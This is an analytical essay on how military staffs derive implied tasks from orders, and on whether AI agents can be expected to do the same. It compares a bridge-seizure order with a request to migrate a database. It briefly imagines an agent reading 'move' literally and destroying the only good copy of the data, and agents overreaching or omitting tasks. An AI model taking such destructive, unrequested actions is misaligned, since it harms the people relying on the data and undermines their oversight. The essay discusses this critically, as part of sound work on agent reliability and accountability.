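# Shared doctrine, training and accountability as preconditions for inferring implied tasks

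## How military planners derive implied tasks, and the objection to expecting it of AI

In military planning, an implied task is one that an order does not state but that the unit must do to accomplish what the order does state. In the textbook example, a unit ordered to attack an objective on the far bank of a river must first cross the river. No order lists every task, because its writers are short of time, cannot see the ground as the unit will see it, and assume that trained people will fill in the rest. Armies therefore teach officers to work out the implied tasks in a planning step called mission analysis.

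People now give comparable work to AI agents, programs that use a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to read and produce language) to run commands, operate other software and carry out jobs with many steps. Someone who gives an agent a job in plain English also leaves most of it unsaid, and it seems natural to expect the agent to infer the rest, as a commander expects a staff to do. One objection is that staffs can do this only because they and their commanders have read the same manuals, attended the same schools and will answer for their mistakes, and that none of this is true of software.

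The *planner* is the headquarters or person that writes the order or request. The *executor* is the subordinate command with its staff, or the AI agent, that receives it and must work out what it leaves unsaid. *Doctrine* means the published principles, procedures and defined terms that a force teaches all its members.

### Specified, implied and essential tasks

The U.S. Army field manual *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) describes the American procedure. It replaced several chapters of the Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), including the one on mission analysis. The vocabulary is older than either manual and differs little between services and countries.

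A *specified task* is one that higher headquarters explicitly assigns to the unit. Marine Corps University teaches students to record every specified task that concerns any element of their unit, including those deep in the order, such as the one in paragraph 3.c.(4)(c)3 in one of its exercises. An *implied task* is one that the order does not state but that the unit must perform to accomplish a specified task. Under Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, staffs find implied tasks by analysing the order and the commander's guidance and by considering what the adversary might do. An *essential task* is a specified or implied task that the unit must accomplish for the mission to succeed.

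### The derivation

Mission analysis comes early in military planning. The cover of the U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* shows the sequence: the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops possible courses of action, analyses and compares them, gets one approved and produces the orders for the units below.

The staff starts by reading the order from higher headquarters, its main source of tasks, and its own commander's initial intent and guidance, which set out the problem and the purpose of the operation. (A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits.) *Decision Making*, an appendix to the older Army manual FM 7-30, puts the mission and intent of the headquarters two levels up first, so that a brigade commander understands the brigade's part in the wider operation.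 These are followed by the specified and implied tasks, the limitations on what the unit may do, the essential task, and finally a restated mission.

For each specified task, the staff in effect asks whether doing exactly that and nothing else would work and serve the purpose. Anything still lacking is a candidate implied task. The exercise in Marine Corps University's *3-10 Implied Tasks* gives a formation the specified task of being prepared to shift its main effort to stability operations in Tunisia. The two implied tasks in the model answer are to position forces so they can switch immediately and to be prepared to provide humanitarian assistance at once. A careful reader could infer the first from the sentence itself, since forces in the wrong place are not prepared. But the sentence doesn't mention food or shelter, so a student can infer the second only by already knowing what stability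 operations usually involve.

The staff then shortens the list. The Sri Lankan rule excludes routine tasks, tasks inherent in the unit's job and tasks that its standing procedures already cover. This leaves out a great deal. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* recommends that standing procedures settle matters such as what one platoon does when its neighbour meets the enemy and how a company crosses dangerous ground, and that units train on them until they can plan quickly. From the remaining tasks, the staff picks those that the commander's purpose depends on. According to Marine Corps University's *3-11 Essential Tasks*, these make up the mission statement.

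The commander approves that statement, and with it the staff's reading of the order. Under the procedure in Marine Corps University's *7-30 Tasks*, the staff later goes back to its lists, before the commander signs the unit's own order, and makes sure it has assigned every specified and implied task to a unit.

Military planners find it hard to derive implied tasks. *Planning Pathology* (Krajacich, 2018) describes planners and students at the U.S. Naval War College struggling to decide what counts as one. *Military Decision-Making Process // Organizing and Conducting Planning* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduces a handbook that the Army issued to reverse negative trends its observers had seen in exercises, and reports that staffs do better when they have trained on the process beforehand. So the human performance that AI agents supposedly cannot match depends on training and is rather uneven, and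 a commander reviews the work before anyone acts on it.

### A bridge by 0600

In an invented example, a brigade of several thousand soldiers orders one of its battalions to seize a bridge by 0600 so that the brigade can cross. The enemy holds the bridge, and high ground overlooks the far bank. A trained staff might write down most of the following.

| Implied task | Source | How it follows |
|---|---|---|
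| Scout the approaches and fix a start time | Order | The staff works backwards from 0600 |
| Stop the defenders from blowing up the bridge | Order | The brigade cannot cross on wreckage |
| Check that the bridge will bear the brigade's heaviest vehicles | Order and terrain | The purpose is a crossing by the whole brigade, and bridges have load limits |
| Get some troops over the river by another route | Terrain | An attack from one end leaves defenders at the other end time to fire their charges |
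| Clear the high ground beyond the far bank | Terrain | Enemy troops there could shoot at the crossing |
| Prepare for a counterattack | Doctrine | Officers learn to expect one after taking a position |
| Mark routes, post guides and agree recognition signals | Doctrine | Moving one unit through another's positions has a set procedure |
| Report the capture, evacuate the wounded, share out ammunition | Custom | The battalion always does these things, so the staff leaves them off the written list |

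In the second row, the brigade orders the battalion to "seize" the bridge. The glossary printed by the hobby magazine Armchair General defines "seize" as clearing an area and gaining control of it, and "secure" as gaining possession of a position and deploying to prevent its destruction or loss. The verb "seize" alone therefore does not oblige the battalion to keep the bridge standing, and a battalion that captured both ends of a destroyed bridge would arguably have followed the instruction to seize it. Keeping the bridge standing is the most important implied task in the order, and it comes from the words "so that the brigade can cross", so a staff that knew the glossary but overlooked the purpose would miss it.

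Three tasks now look essential, two of them implied: taking the bridge, keeping it intact, and holding it until the brigade has crossed. The restated mission includes all three and might read "The battalion seizes the bridge intact by 0600 and holds it until the brigade has crossed."

The battalion needs to know how long the brigade will take to cross, which unit will come first and what radio frequency it will use. These are facts and decisions that the staff must get from someone else, not implied tasks it can derive from the order and the map. A workable test is to imagine two equally well-trained staffs analysing the same order separately. Both would conclude that the battalion must keep the bridge standing, but they could only guess at the radio frequency, and their guesses would differ. For information like this, the staff should ask the brigade.

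Implied tasks and missing information sometimes overlap. The load limit of the bridge is missing information, but the battalion can send an engineer to look, so finding out becomes an implied task. The distinction still matters because each way of confusing the two leads to a different mistake. An executor that takes missing information for something it can derive will guess, and may do something the planner did not want done (*overreach*). An executor that takes an implied task for missing information may wait for instructions that the planner saw no need to give, leaving undone a task the planner wanted done (*omission*).

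### A database by tonight

Compare a request that a manager might type to an AI agent: "move the customer database to the new server tonight."

Some of the tasks the request leaves out follow from the request itself. The agent must copy the data, confirm that the copy is complete, and redirect every program that used the old server to the new one, since the manager would not consider the database moved if the company's website could not connect to it. Other tasks depend on the state of the machines, which matters here as terrain does for the battalion. The agent must check that the new server has enough disk space and runs a compatible version of the database software. If customers are still placing orders during the copying, it must also pause or capture those writes, or some orders will exist only on the old server. Published good practice in system administration, the nearest thing to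 doctrine here, adds a backup before the work starts, a test that the backup restores, and a way to switch back if the new server fails. The firm's own customs may add more. Perhaps someone always warns the night support desk, or an undocumented billing program reads the database overnight.

Some information is missing, and reasoning about databases won't reveal it. Examples are which server the manager meant, if the firm has bought two new ones, and how many minutes offline the sales department will tolerate.

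The two cases are similar so far, but they differ in two ways. First, the brigade gave a purpose and the manager did not, even though much depends on it. If the lease on the old server ends at midnight, a backup on that server is worthless. If the firm suspects an intruder on the old machine, copying every user account and scheduled job across without inspection may bring the intruder along, even though it would ordinarily be the conscientious thing to do. Second, a soldier can look up "seize", but "move" has no agreed definition that binds both the manager and the agent. Moving a file usually deletes the original, whereas a careful engineer who moves a database leaves the old one untouched for days in case something goes wrong. An agent that took the word literally could destroy the only good copy while following its instructions.

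A freelance administrator hired that same afternoon would know the trade but nothing about the billing program, and so would face nearly all of these gaps too. The incompleteness of the request is therefore not a problem specific to AI agents.

### The objection, step by step

The objection to expecting agents to derive implied tasks goes as follows.

1. An order does not determine the tasks. Many different task lists fit the same words.
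2. Among soldiers, shared doctrine, schooling and culture fill the gap, so that the executor arrives at roughly the list the planner had in mind.
3. The prospect of later punishment for bad judgment keeps the executor careful while filling it.
4. An AI agent has neither the shared background nor anything to lose.
5. So the practice of leaving tasks unsaid does not transfer from soldiers to AI agents.

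Freestone makes the fullest published case for the first two steps in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army. The paper dates from July 2025 or later, since its notes cite a web page consulted on 10 July 2025. Freestone starts by contrasting natural language with programming languages. A programmer has to spell out everything the computer will need, while an English speaker leaves much of the meaning to context, such as what both people can see, what they have just said, and what everyone in their culture knows. Military communication falls in between, because standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders and reading messages back make it more explicit than conversation, but it still depends on what Freestone calls "overlapping cultural and institutional knowledge."

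Freestone then quotes *How a Machine Can Understand the Command Intent*, an article by Maarten Schadd and colleagues. They write that a common education, history and mindset "may enlarge the set of intents that do not need to be mentioned", such as that a unit should avoid taking casualties. They add that where education and culture differ, implicit intents may differ too, and the mission may go wrong as a result. Freestone concludes from this that neither machines nor humans can extract implicit intents from commands alone, and that they must already know them or find them in the context.

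That seems right, but its support for the objection is limited. An implicit intent is not quite an implied task. The battalion can work out from the order and the map that it must save the bridge, but not how many casualties the brigade would accept in saving it. The passage from Schadd and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that unspoken values and limits depend on shared background, and weaker evidence that deriving tasks does. The conclusion is also explicitly about commands *alone*, and it applies to people as much as to machines. To turn it into an objection to AI agents in particular, one has to add that agents cannot get the context from anywhere else. Freestone does not really claim this. The paper grants that a model with further training on military tasks, jargon and doctrine would be more likely to interpret commands correctly, which is a concession on step 4.

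Freestone claims that "while the models will improve, the medium (NL) will not", NL being natural language. This is the paper's main point, and its strength depends on where the missing context has to be. Better models won't help if the context must be in the message, which will contain no more than before, but a better-informed executor will help if the executor can supply it. Armies have long relied on this by schooling their officers, though not with complete success. In both of Freestone's examples of vague orders that ended in disaster, the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, the officers who misread the orders served in the same army as the commanders who gave them.

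Step 3 also appears in the paper, in a different form. Freestone argues that people can trust one another's messages partly because of a network of obligations, promises, punishment, guilt and sympathies. Nobody can court-martial an agent, so agents cannot take a place in the rank structure. But this is mostly an argument that the fear of exposure keeps people honest. The objection requires that the fear of consequences also makes people careful when they work out what an order requires. An anecdote from Barton (2025), in *MDMP & Risk*, is more relevant to that claim. Barton, a U.S. Army major, recalls a battalion's second-in-command presenting the staff's problem statement in a bored voice, and the commander then harshly attacking the staff's professionalism. The same thing happened to Barton twice, under two commanders. The staff may well have taken more trouble over its next problem statement,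 though at the time Barton was merely bewildered that anyone could care so much about one.

Freestone recommends that the Army confine language models and agents to non-operational work in which errors have insignificant or minor consequences, such as summarising, translating and searching internal databases. The Army should not use agents for direct action or autonomous decisions in open-ended environments, or let them issue orders, and a human should approve any output that may lead to action outside the system. As a minimum safeguard, Freestone wants systems to give a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains, before acting, how he or she intends to accomplish the mission. Freestone considers the risk of misunderstood orders a problem even if agents misunderstand them only as often as people do.

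### Two readings

Step 5 follows from steps 1 to 4 only if nothing else could serve the purpose that shared background and punishment serve among soldiers. How plausible this is depends on which of two purposes is meant, and people who raise the objection often shift between them.

On one reading, an executor needs the preconditions to infer implied tasks correctly at all. Without doctrine, schooling and something at stake, an agent given the bridge order would produce a poor list, forgetting the demolition charges or adding an unwanted attack on a village. People can test this prediction by giving agents and trained staffs the same orders, having experienced planners mark the lists without knowing who wrote them, and counting omissions and overreach. If agents that nobody can punish produce lists as good as the staffs' across many kinds of order, then punishment is not necessary for inferring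 the tasks correctly, though it may serve other purposes. The need for doctrine is harder to test because a language model has probably read a fair amount of it. Good results would show that an executor can acquire the background without attending the schools, but would leave open whether it could do without the background.

On the other reading, the preconditions have to be in place before anyone may *rely* on the inference. The objector can then grant that the agent usually gets the list right. The manager who goes to bed while an agent moves the database still needs some idea of when the agent goes wrong, a decent chance that somebody notices in time, and a person who has to answer for the loss if nobody does. With a human staff, shared schooling makes the errors fairly predictable, the commander's approval catches some of them, and the threat to careers gives everyone a reason to check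 carefully. A high score on a test of task lists doesn't directly provide any of these safeguards.

An executor can be reliable even if it cannot be punished. A pharmacist can rely on a set of scales because someone calibrates them and someone is accountable for the calibration. A similar arrangement may not work for an agent's judgment, since scales do one thing and an open-ended request can call for almost anything. But on this reading, the dispute is at least as much about how the agent is checked and who is accountable for it as about its abilities.

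The reliance reading is the one that applies to current proposals. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose having a language model interpret the operational plan as part of mission analysis. They observe that military decisions require accountability and a justification in doctrine, and that systems that learn to go straight from raw data to a decision are a concern because people cannot easily see how they reached the decision. That concern would remain even if an agent produced a flawless task list for the bridge.

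Freestone's recommendations also make most sense on this reading, although much of the argument for them concerns the other one. The paper would allow an agent to sort incoming information into important and unimportant, because the worst outcome is a missed item or a false alarm, and the Army can decide in advance to tolerate both. The test is how much damage a wrong inference can do. By that test, it would be unwise to leave an agent to move a customer database unsupervised overnight, even if it has moved a hundred without a mistake.

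## What shared doctrine contributes

The brigade's order for the bridge is one sentence long, but a trained staff can draw a page of tasks from it. Some of those tasks come from the map, some from the brigade's purpose, and many of the rest from publications that both headquarters have. Armies give certain verbs fixed definitions, write standing procedures for common situations, and lay out every order in the same sequence. Each of these practices lets the writer leave something out of the order.

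### What the verb carries

The US Army's *Tactics* (2023) lists 27 "tactical mission tasks", terms with military definitions that commanders use to state what a unit must achieve. One of them is "follow and support". A brigade that gives a battalion this task is telling it to expect nine kinds of work behind the leading unit, including destroying enemy troops that the leading unit bypassed, clearing obstacles, guarding prisoners and controlling displaced civilians. Someone who didn't know the manual would probably take the phrase to mean staying close and helping.

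The verb in an order can also determine what a unit is free to do. If the brigade orders a battalion to "defend" a position, the battalion's commander may move off it, but if the order is to "retain" the position, the commander has to find out exactly what conditions would allow the battalion to leave.

Three of the definitions matter for the bridge.

- To *seize* is the task in which a unit "takes possession of a designated area by using overwhelming force". Afterwards the enemy can no longer hit the objective with direct fire, meaning fire from weapons aimed straight at a visible target, and the unit removes any enemy troops left inside.
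- To *secure* something is to keep the enemy from damaging or destroying it, whether it is a body of troops, a building or a stretch of ground. This includes stopping artillery fire that an enemy observer watches and corrects. It does not always require troops on the spot.
- To *clear* is the task in which a unit "eliminates all enemy forces within an assigned area", by destroying them, capturing them or making them leave. It always calls for thorough reconnaissance and usually takes a good deal of time.

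| Order | Tasks that follow from the verb | What the verb leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the bridge | Attack the defenders, and deal with any weapon that has a straight shot at the bridge, including those on the high ground | Whether the bridge must survive, and what to do about artillery out of sight |
| Secure the bridge | Take it first, since the enemy holds it, then stop anyone blowing it up and find the observers who could direct artillery onto it | Whether troops have to stand on the bridge itself |
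| Clear the bridge and its approaches | Scout the whole area, search every building and trench, and handle the prisoners | Whether the bridge must survive, and whether to stay afterwards |

If the order said "secure", the staff could learn from the verb itself that the bridge must stay standing, without relying on the brigade's stated purpose. The battalion would also need different troops, because some would have to search well away from the river for people carrying binoculars and radios.

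The word "clear" can be misunderstood because engineers also use it to mean removing an obstacle completely, which they usually do after the fighting units have moved on. When ordered to "clear the bridge", an infantry battalion prepares for a fight and an engineer company prepares to lift mines, and each may think the order is unambiguous.

Some definitions also specify what the commander must supply. "Secure" should come with a duration, either a time or an event, and "interdict" (stopping or delaying the enemy's use of a route or area) with both a duration and the exact effect the commander wants. A staff told to "secure the bridge" with no end point therefore knows that the brigade has left out the duration and can ask for it. This helps the staff distinguish implied tasks from missing information, which an untrained reader has to do unaided. An instruction such as "move the database"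 has no comparable definition listing the details it should include.

Most words in an order are not on the list. Commanders may use any others they like, and the US Army acknowledges that many of these have only their everyday English meaning. It advises commanders to attach a solid purpose to the task, as the brigade did.

### Procedures and layout

A standing operating procedure is a unit's written routine for something it does often. Because everyone in the battalion has practised evacuating the wounded and reporting a captured position, the brigade's order can leave both out. Procedures can also fix the meaning of words. "H-hour" normally means the moment when the main body of an attacking force crosses its start line. But the US Army lets the headquarters planning an operation use the term for the start of another phase, such as a parachute landing, and that headquarters usually records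 its definition in its own procedures. A battalion on loan from another brigade that knows the published manual but not those procedures could expect its artillery support at the wrong time.

Standing procedures are as easy to read as any manual, but they are local. IT departments have similar documents called runbooks, which list the steps for routine jobs such as restoring a backup. An agent can follow a runbook if someone gives it one, but nothing in the manager's request indicates that one exists, so the agent has to know to ask, as the borrowed battalion does.

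The standard layout of orders also makes omissions easier to notice. NATO and American forces use five headings, which Freestone lists as situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. The battalion will look for its radio frequencies under the last heading. If it finds none, either the usual ones apply or somebody forgot to include them, and the battalion can find out by calling the brigade. A typed request to an agent has no heading for acceptable downtime. If the manager doesn't mention it, any amount might be fine, or none, and quite possibly the manager never thought about it.

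A gap on a military map can convey a definite instruction. When the Army gives an attacking unit a "zone", it draws boundaries behind the unit and on both sides but leaves the front open so that the unit can move faster. A trained officer knows from the open front that the unit may keep advancing, unless the staff has drawn a separate limit of advance. A civilian might think the map was unfinished.

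### When the words slip

All this depends on people using terms as the manuals define them, and they often don't. *Terminology and Graphics*, from the Marine Air-Ground Task Force Staff Training Program (MSTP), reports that staffs use terms loosely, choose terms without considering the troops and time they imply, and let a term change as it passes down the chain of command. In one example, a task to "seize" in the higher headquarters' order becomes "secure" in the division's.

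Under the definitions those trainers quote, seizing a place includes clearing it, whereas securing it may not involve occupying it and can take far less time and fewer resources. If the division's order used the wrong verb, its regiments would reason correctly from it but arrive at the wrong tasks. Nobody could find the mistake by reading only that order, because it would be a valid order in itself.

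The trainers give no figures, and because their job is to correct staff work, they may remember the bad examples best. Still, the officers concerned served in one corps and had the same dictionaries, so a lack of access to doctrine is unlikely to explain their trouble.

Definitions also change. The older definition of "secure" that MSTP quotes, like the one in the magazine glossary, includes gaining possession of a position. The Army's 2023 definition does not mention possession, and its explanation adds protection from observed artillery fire. An officer who learned the older definition would expect "secure" to be the less demanding task, but under the newer one it may well be the more demanding. The US Army's *Operational Terms*, the dictionary that commanders and staffs should use when writing instructions, has an online companion that the Army updates every month.

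A phrase can also sound familiar but have no agreed definition. In a peace enforcement operation, outside troops use or threaten force to make the parties to a conflict comply with resolutions meant to restore peace. A division in such an operation might order its units to "establish a buffer zone" between two armed factions, even though no manual its officers know defines the term.

Everyone understands the phrase well enough to pass it on, but companies interpret it differently when they have to turn it into tasks. One company digs in along a line and stops all movement across it. Another runs patrols and lets farmers through to their fields. A third disarms the local police, whom a neighbouring company has been escorting. Each company's tasks are a sensible reading of the phrase, but because they differ, the factions soon discover which stretch is easiest to cross.

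The US Army dictionary now defines a buffer zone as a defined area that a peace operations force controls and from which it has excluded the warring parties. Using this definition, the companies would agree that they had to get the fighters out and then control the ground. They would still have to ask how wide the zone was, whether the police counted as fighters, and what to do about the farmers. So the definition would make their task lists much more similar, though not identical. For terms that aren't in the manuals, MSTP recommends that commanders explain their meaning in the order or attach a glossary.

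### Coalitions

Coalition operations are the closest thing to a natural test of how much shared doctrine matters, because the partners read different manuals, attend different schools and often speak different languages. If the objection to AI agents is right about people, coalition staffs should be worse at inferring one another's unstated tasks than staffs from a single army. Schadd and colleagues' warning about differences in education and culture is consistent with this prediction.

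The best-known success, the 1991 coalition's campaign against Iraq, appears to count against the idea that only armies with a common upbringing can work quickly together. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, credits the speed with which the coalition dismantled Iraq's command network to mental models that leaders and staffs shared across national boundaries. He argues that these models, rooted in doctrine and experience, let them act without constant coordination. If he is right, armies from different countries can acquire enough common doctrine to work together quickly.

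But Farnell asserts this without testing it. The coalition also had more than five months to prepare between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the start of the air campaign, and he offers no slower or less successful coalition for comparison. A proper test would compare the tasks that coalition staffs and single-nation staffs derived from the same order. Neither his article nor the passage from Schadd and colleagues reports such a test.

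Military vocabularies differ even within the United States. The US Army dictionary prints separate Army and Marine Corps definitions for some terms. A "call forward area" is a waiting area near a river crossing in the Army and part of a departure airfield in the Marine Corps. For the Army, a bridgehead is an area on the enemy's side of an obstacle that is large enough for most of the crossing force, with ground suitable for defending the crossing sites and shelter from direct fire. For the Marine Corps, it is any ground held, or to be gained, on the enemy's side. An Army battalion ordered to establish a bridgehead would therefore have several more implied tasks than a Marine battalion given the same order.

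Coalitions make up for missing common doctrine partly by agreeing on standards. The same dictionary implements three NATO agreements, covering country codes, the labels for identifying forces, and a shared database of terms. It also marks definitions by their origin and refers staffs of multinational headquarters to multinational doctrine as well. This is useful but laborious. "Seize," for example, has one definition in the Army and another in American joint operations, where it means that troops physically occupy and control an area, so an officer has to know which headquarters is using the word before looking it up.

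Another remedy is the liaison officer, whom one force places in another's headquarters to explain its orders and notice when the hosts have misread them. Liaison officers are used even within one country's forces, as when an air liaison officer sits with a ground unit as its commander's main adviser on air power. The liaison officer supplies background the host staff lacks, so the practice doesn't show that a staff can manage without it. Each partner also has to give up some of its better officers, since a liaison officer who doesn't know the home force well is of little use.

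Planners can also write more down, but *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) explains what an army gives up by doing so. Under mission command, the American approach in which subordinates decide how to carry out a commander's intent, detailed information flows up from the field and short directives flow down. The paper cites research by Eppler and Mengis, which found that decisions improve as people receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse. If that holds for orders, a planner who spells out everything for an unfamiliar partner will take longer to write the order and eventually bury the important tasks among the obvious ones. The argument also applies to long prompts for AI agents, though the research concerned people, and the point at which more information makes decisions worse may be different for agents.

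Compatible software does not ensure that its users understand terms the same way. Matei and Reed report that Ukraine's battlefield software, DELTA, proved compatible with 15 command systems from 10 countries at a NATO exercise in July 2024. But two systems can exchange the word "bridgehead" without error while their users picture different amounts of ground.

### Orders written for machines

Since the late 1990s, military researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity by writing orders in a battle management language, a formal language with a fixed vocabulary and strict grammar that software can process. The order for the bridge would become a record with separate entries for who acts (the battalion), what it does (seize), where (the coordinates of the bridge), when (complete by 0600) and why (to let the brigade cross). A program could reject the record if any entry were blank.

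Pullen's *C-BML History and Standards* traces Coalition Battle Management Language from early work at DARPA, the American defence research agency, through two NATO working groups to a published standard. The work is part of a wider effort to connect command systems with simulations. The language suits that effort because simulated troops have no captain to supply what an order leaves out. Its development was planned in three overlapping stages, covering vocabulary, grammar and finally an ontology, a formal account of what the terms mean and how they relate.

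These languages still depend on shared doctrine. Their designers take the meanings of terms from existing doctrine, so "seize" in the record has the meaning given in the manuals on which the standard is based. Background knowledge that officers would otherwise share implicitly is written into a specification that every participating country has to agree on. The designers also have to state things that a human reader usually sees at once and hardly notices knowing, such as whether a restriction is meant to achieve something or to avoid something.

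The languages have not displaced English either. Freestone finds that no language yet serves communication among people and communication with machines at the same time, because anything based on ordinary language is still too imprecise for a machine to act on. Language models have weakened that reason, since they do act on ordinary language, although Freestone's worry is whether they act on it correctly. A formal language ensures that every reader takes the same meaning from what the planner wrote, but no improvement in its grammar can supply what the planner left out. The bridge record would tell a program exactly who was to seize what and by when. The program would have no basis for keeping the bridge standing unless somebody had also told it, in a form it could use, that a brigade cannot cross a wrecked bridge. A lieutenant already knows this, but the program's designers would have to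 anticipate thousands of such facts.

### Text and habit

The US Army uses the term "science of tactics" for the understanding of those aspects of tactics that people can measure and codify. Most of what this section has described belongs there. The task verbs, the headings of an order and the conventions of the map are all text, and much of it is open to anyone because the Army has approved both its tactics manual and its dictionary for unlimited public release. A civilian could learn the 27 tasks in a month. The claim that an AI agent cannot share the background is therefore weak when applied to published doctrine. Standing procedures are also text, but a planner has to give them to the agent.

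Shared doctrine is also partly habit, in how people use the text. An officer who reads "secure" has to judge whether this headquarters chose the word with care. Suppose the brigade wrote "secure the bridge" and meant only "take it". An executor that knew the 2023 definition and applied it literally would overreach by sending patrols to hunt for artillery observers the brigade never had in mind, and might then be short of men at the bridge. A staff that had worked with the brigade before would be more likely to query the word.

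Unlike ordinary knowledge, shared doctrine can't be acquired by one party alone. An agent can learn what "seize" means by itself, but the definition helps only if the person giving the order follows it too. A firm could write a page defining "move", "archive" and "delete" for requests about its databases, and the agent could apply it from the first day. The managers would also have to learn the definitions and remember them late in the evening with a lease about to expire. Even Marine staffs, who routinely work with official dictionaries, turn "seize" into "secure".

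## What shared schooling and service contribute

The objection to AI agents rests on the assumption that people with the same schooling and service read an order in much the same way, but trained officers did rather badly when Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, tested how well they understood one another. His test came before the computer scientist Paul Cohen wrote, in *Deep Understanding of Courses of Action* (1999), that commanders generally communicate with well-trained people, that "people are very good at understanding", and that computers are not.

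### What a school adds to a manual

A manual can define "seize", but an officer also has to judge how many troops the job needs, what to do first, and when a plan is good enough to issue. Military schools teach this through cases. The student receives a map, a description of the enemy and an order from an imaginary headquarters, and writes an order in reply, which an instructor criticises. If a student forgot to keep the bridge standing, the instructor would point out the mistake in front of the class. After enough of these exercises, the students share an understanding of what a competent answer looks like, most of it unwritten.

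Much of the method came from Prussia, whose staff officers trained on map problems, war games and rides across real country. A senior officer set the problems and criticised the answers. Prussia's victories between 1864 and 1871 brought foreign visitors. As Patterson recounts in *Commander's Intent* (1995), General William Sherman toured Europe in 1871–72, and Emory Upton followed in 1876 and spent much of his time studying the Prussian staff system. At the Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, Eben Swift modelled the five-paragraph order, which the US Army still uses, on the work of the German writer Otto Griepenkerl.

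Swift also wanted commanders to place staff officers at key points on the battlefield to issue orders in their name as the situation changed. Those officers had to understand the commander's intentions thoroughly. But Swift wrote in 1906 that no subordinate outside the staff needed to know the commander's future intentions, so his system required only a few selected people to share a close understanding.

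Even in Prussia, schooling did not settle how literally an officer should take an order. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, repeats a story about a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following his superior's direction. The major told Prince Frederick Charles that he had been trained to treat a superior's order as the king's own. The prince answered that the king had made him a major believing he would know when not to obey. If the story is true, the army had taught the major to follow orders more literally than the prince expected.

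Around 2000, students at every level of American military schooling, from the captains' courses to the Army War College, practised writing statements of intent. They had almost no opportunity to practise communicating one to subordinates, or interpreting someone else's after the plan had failed. Those skills are hard to teach in a classroom because they depend on the personalities and the situation. The schools therefore gave officers much more practice as planners than as executors, although most officers have to be both.

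### Four battalions and 32 surprises

Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe the experiment in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*. They were interested in surprises because plans rarely cover everything. Woods and two colleagues had earlier found that when people worked with an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules), the correct way to solve a problem differed from the planned one in 78% of cases. An order's statement of intent is supposed to guide subordinates when the plan doesn't fit.

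Four active-duty battalions took part: two armour, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be prepared to counterattack, based on a scenario from the Army's National Training Center in California. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander. They thought the purpose was to practise writing orders.

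An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the companies had completed their missions with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. The researchers made sure the statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response in both cases.

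Each battalion commander first read the reports and said how they expected the company commanders to respond. The company commanders read the same reports and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commanders then watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched their intent. Sixteen company commanders responded to two reports each, producing 32 episodes.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck then removed six of them. In three, the company commander correctly chose to stay in place, but only because he had misread the information. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a response substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of the 32 responses.

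The fairest figure is 14, or 44%, whether one cares only about what the company does or about whether the officer understood. The first measure counts the three lucky responses as successes and excludes the three divergent ones, while the second does the reverse. The lucky responses are also a reason to be careful when testing AI agents, because an agent that gets the right answer by misreading the situation may well get the next one wrong.

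The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the data showed no sign that longer service helped. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but if serving together were the main thing that lets an executor infer a planner's intent, one would expect the officers who had served for many months to do noticeably better.

The successful company commanders began by establishing where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and to the statement of intent, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally did not mention the statement of intent at all. Shattuck also found these problems among them:

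- **Faulty tactical knowledge.** One commander decided to reposition his unit when there wasn't enough time, and the enemy would have struck its flank as it moved.
- **Discomfort with uncertainty.** A few would not act until they had more information.
- **Misreading the situation.** Some received information about the enemy but did not take it into account.
- **Rigid adherence to procedure.** Some kept to their assigned mission when an unexpected event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the larger objective.
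- **Disagreement over terms.** In some cases the battalion commander and the company commander had different definitions of a doctrinal term, such as "delay".

Delaying an enemy roughly means giving up ground to gain time. If one officer thinks mainly about preserving the force and another mainly about gaining time, the first will fall back earlier, and both will believe they are following the order. Common schooling is supposed to prevent this sort of misunderstanding.

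But few of the failures were of this sort. An officer who misjudged how long a move would take had made an ordinary mistake, and his commander would have seen it as one. Woods and other colleagues had noticed two similar kinds of error among nuclear plant operators. Some kept following a procedure after circumstances had changed, which tends to produce omission, and others improvised without knowing enough to do it well, which tends to produce overreach. Neither error necessarily results from an officer and his superior having attended different schools.

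### How much the experiment can bear

Four battalions are a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval around the 34% figure runs from about 20% to about 52%. The true uncertainty is greater, because that interval treats the 32 episodes as independent, when each company commander supplied two and each battalion commander judged eight. All the officers also came from the combat arms of one army in the 1990s.

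The situation reports were also deliberately awkward, and Shattuck did not ask anyone to read an order and list its implied tasks. The same company commanders might well have produced very similar task lists from the original order, because listing tasks from an order is much closer to what they had practised at school. The results are therefore better evidence about what happens when the plan no longer fits the situation than about routine mission analysis.

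Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, criticises the experiment's measure of success. The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether each response matched their own solution, so some of the 15 rejected responses might still have been within the commanders' intent. He suspects that this criterion reflects an American habit of expecting subordinates to find the commander's solution, whereas the British and Canadian armies tend to set boundaries and accept any solution inside them. He considers the evidence for this national difference inconclusive.

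His point about the criterion is important for implied tasks. Suppose the brigade commander in the bridge example would have sent troops across the river upstream by boat, but the battalion commander uses a ford downstream. The two plans do not match on a strict comparison, but the bridge survives and the brigade crosses, so the brigade commander would probably be delighted.

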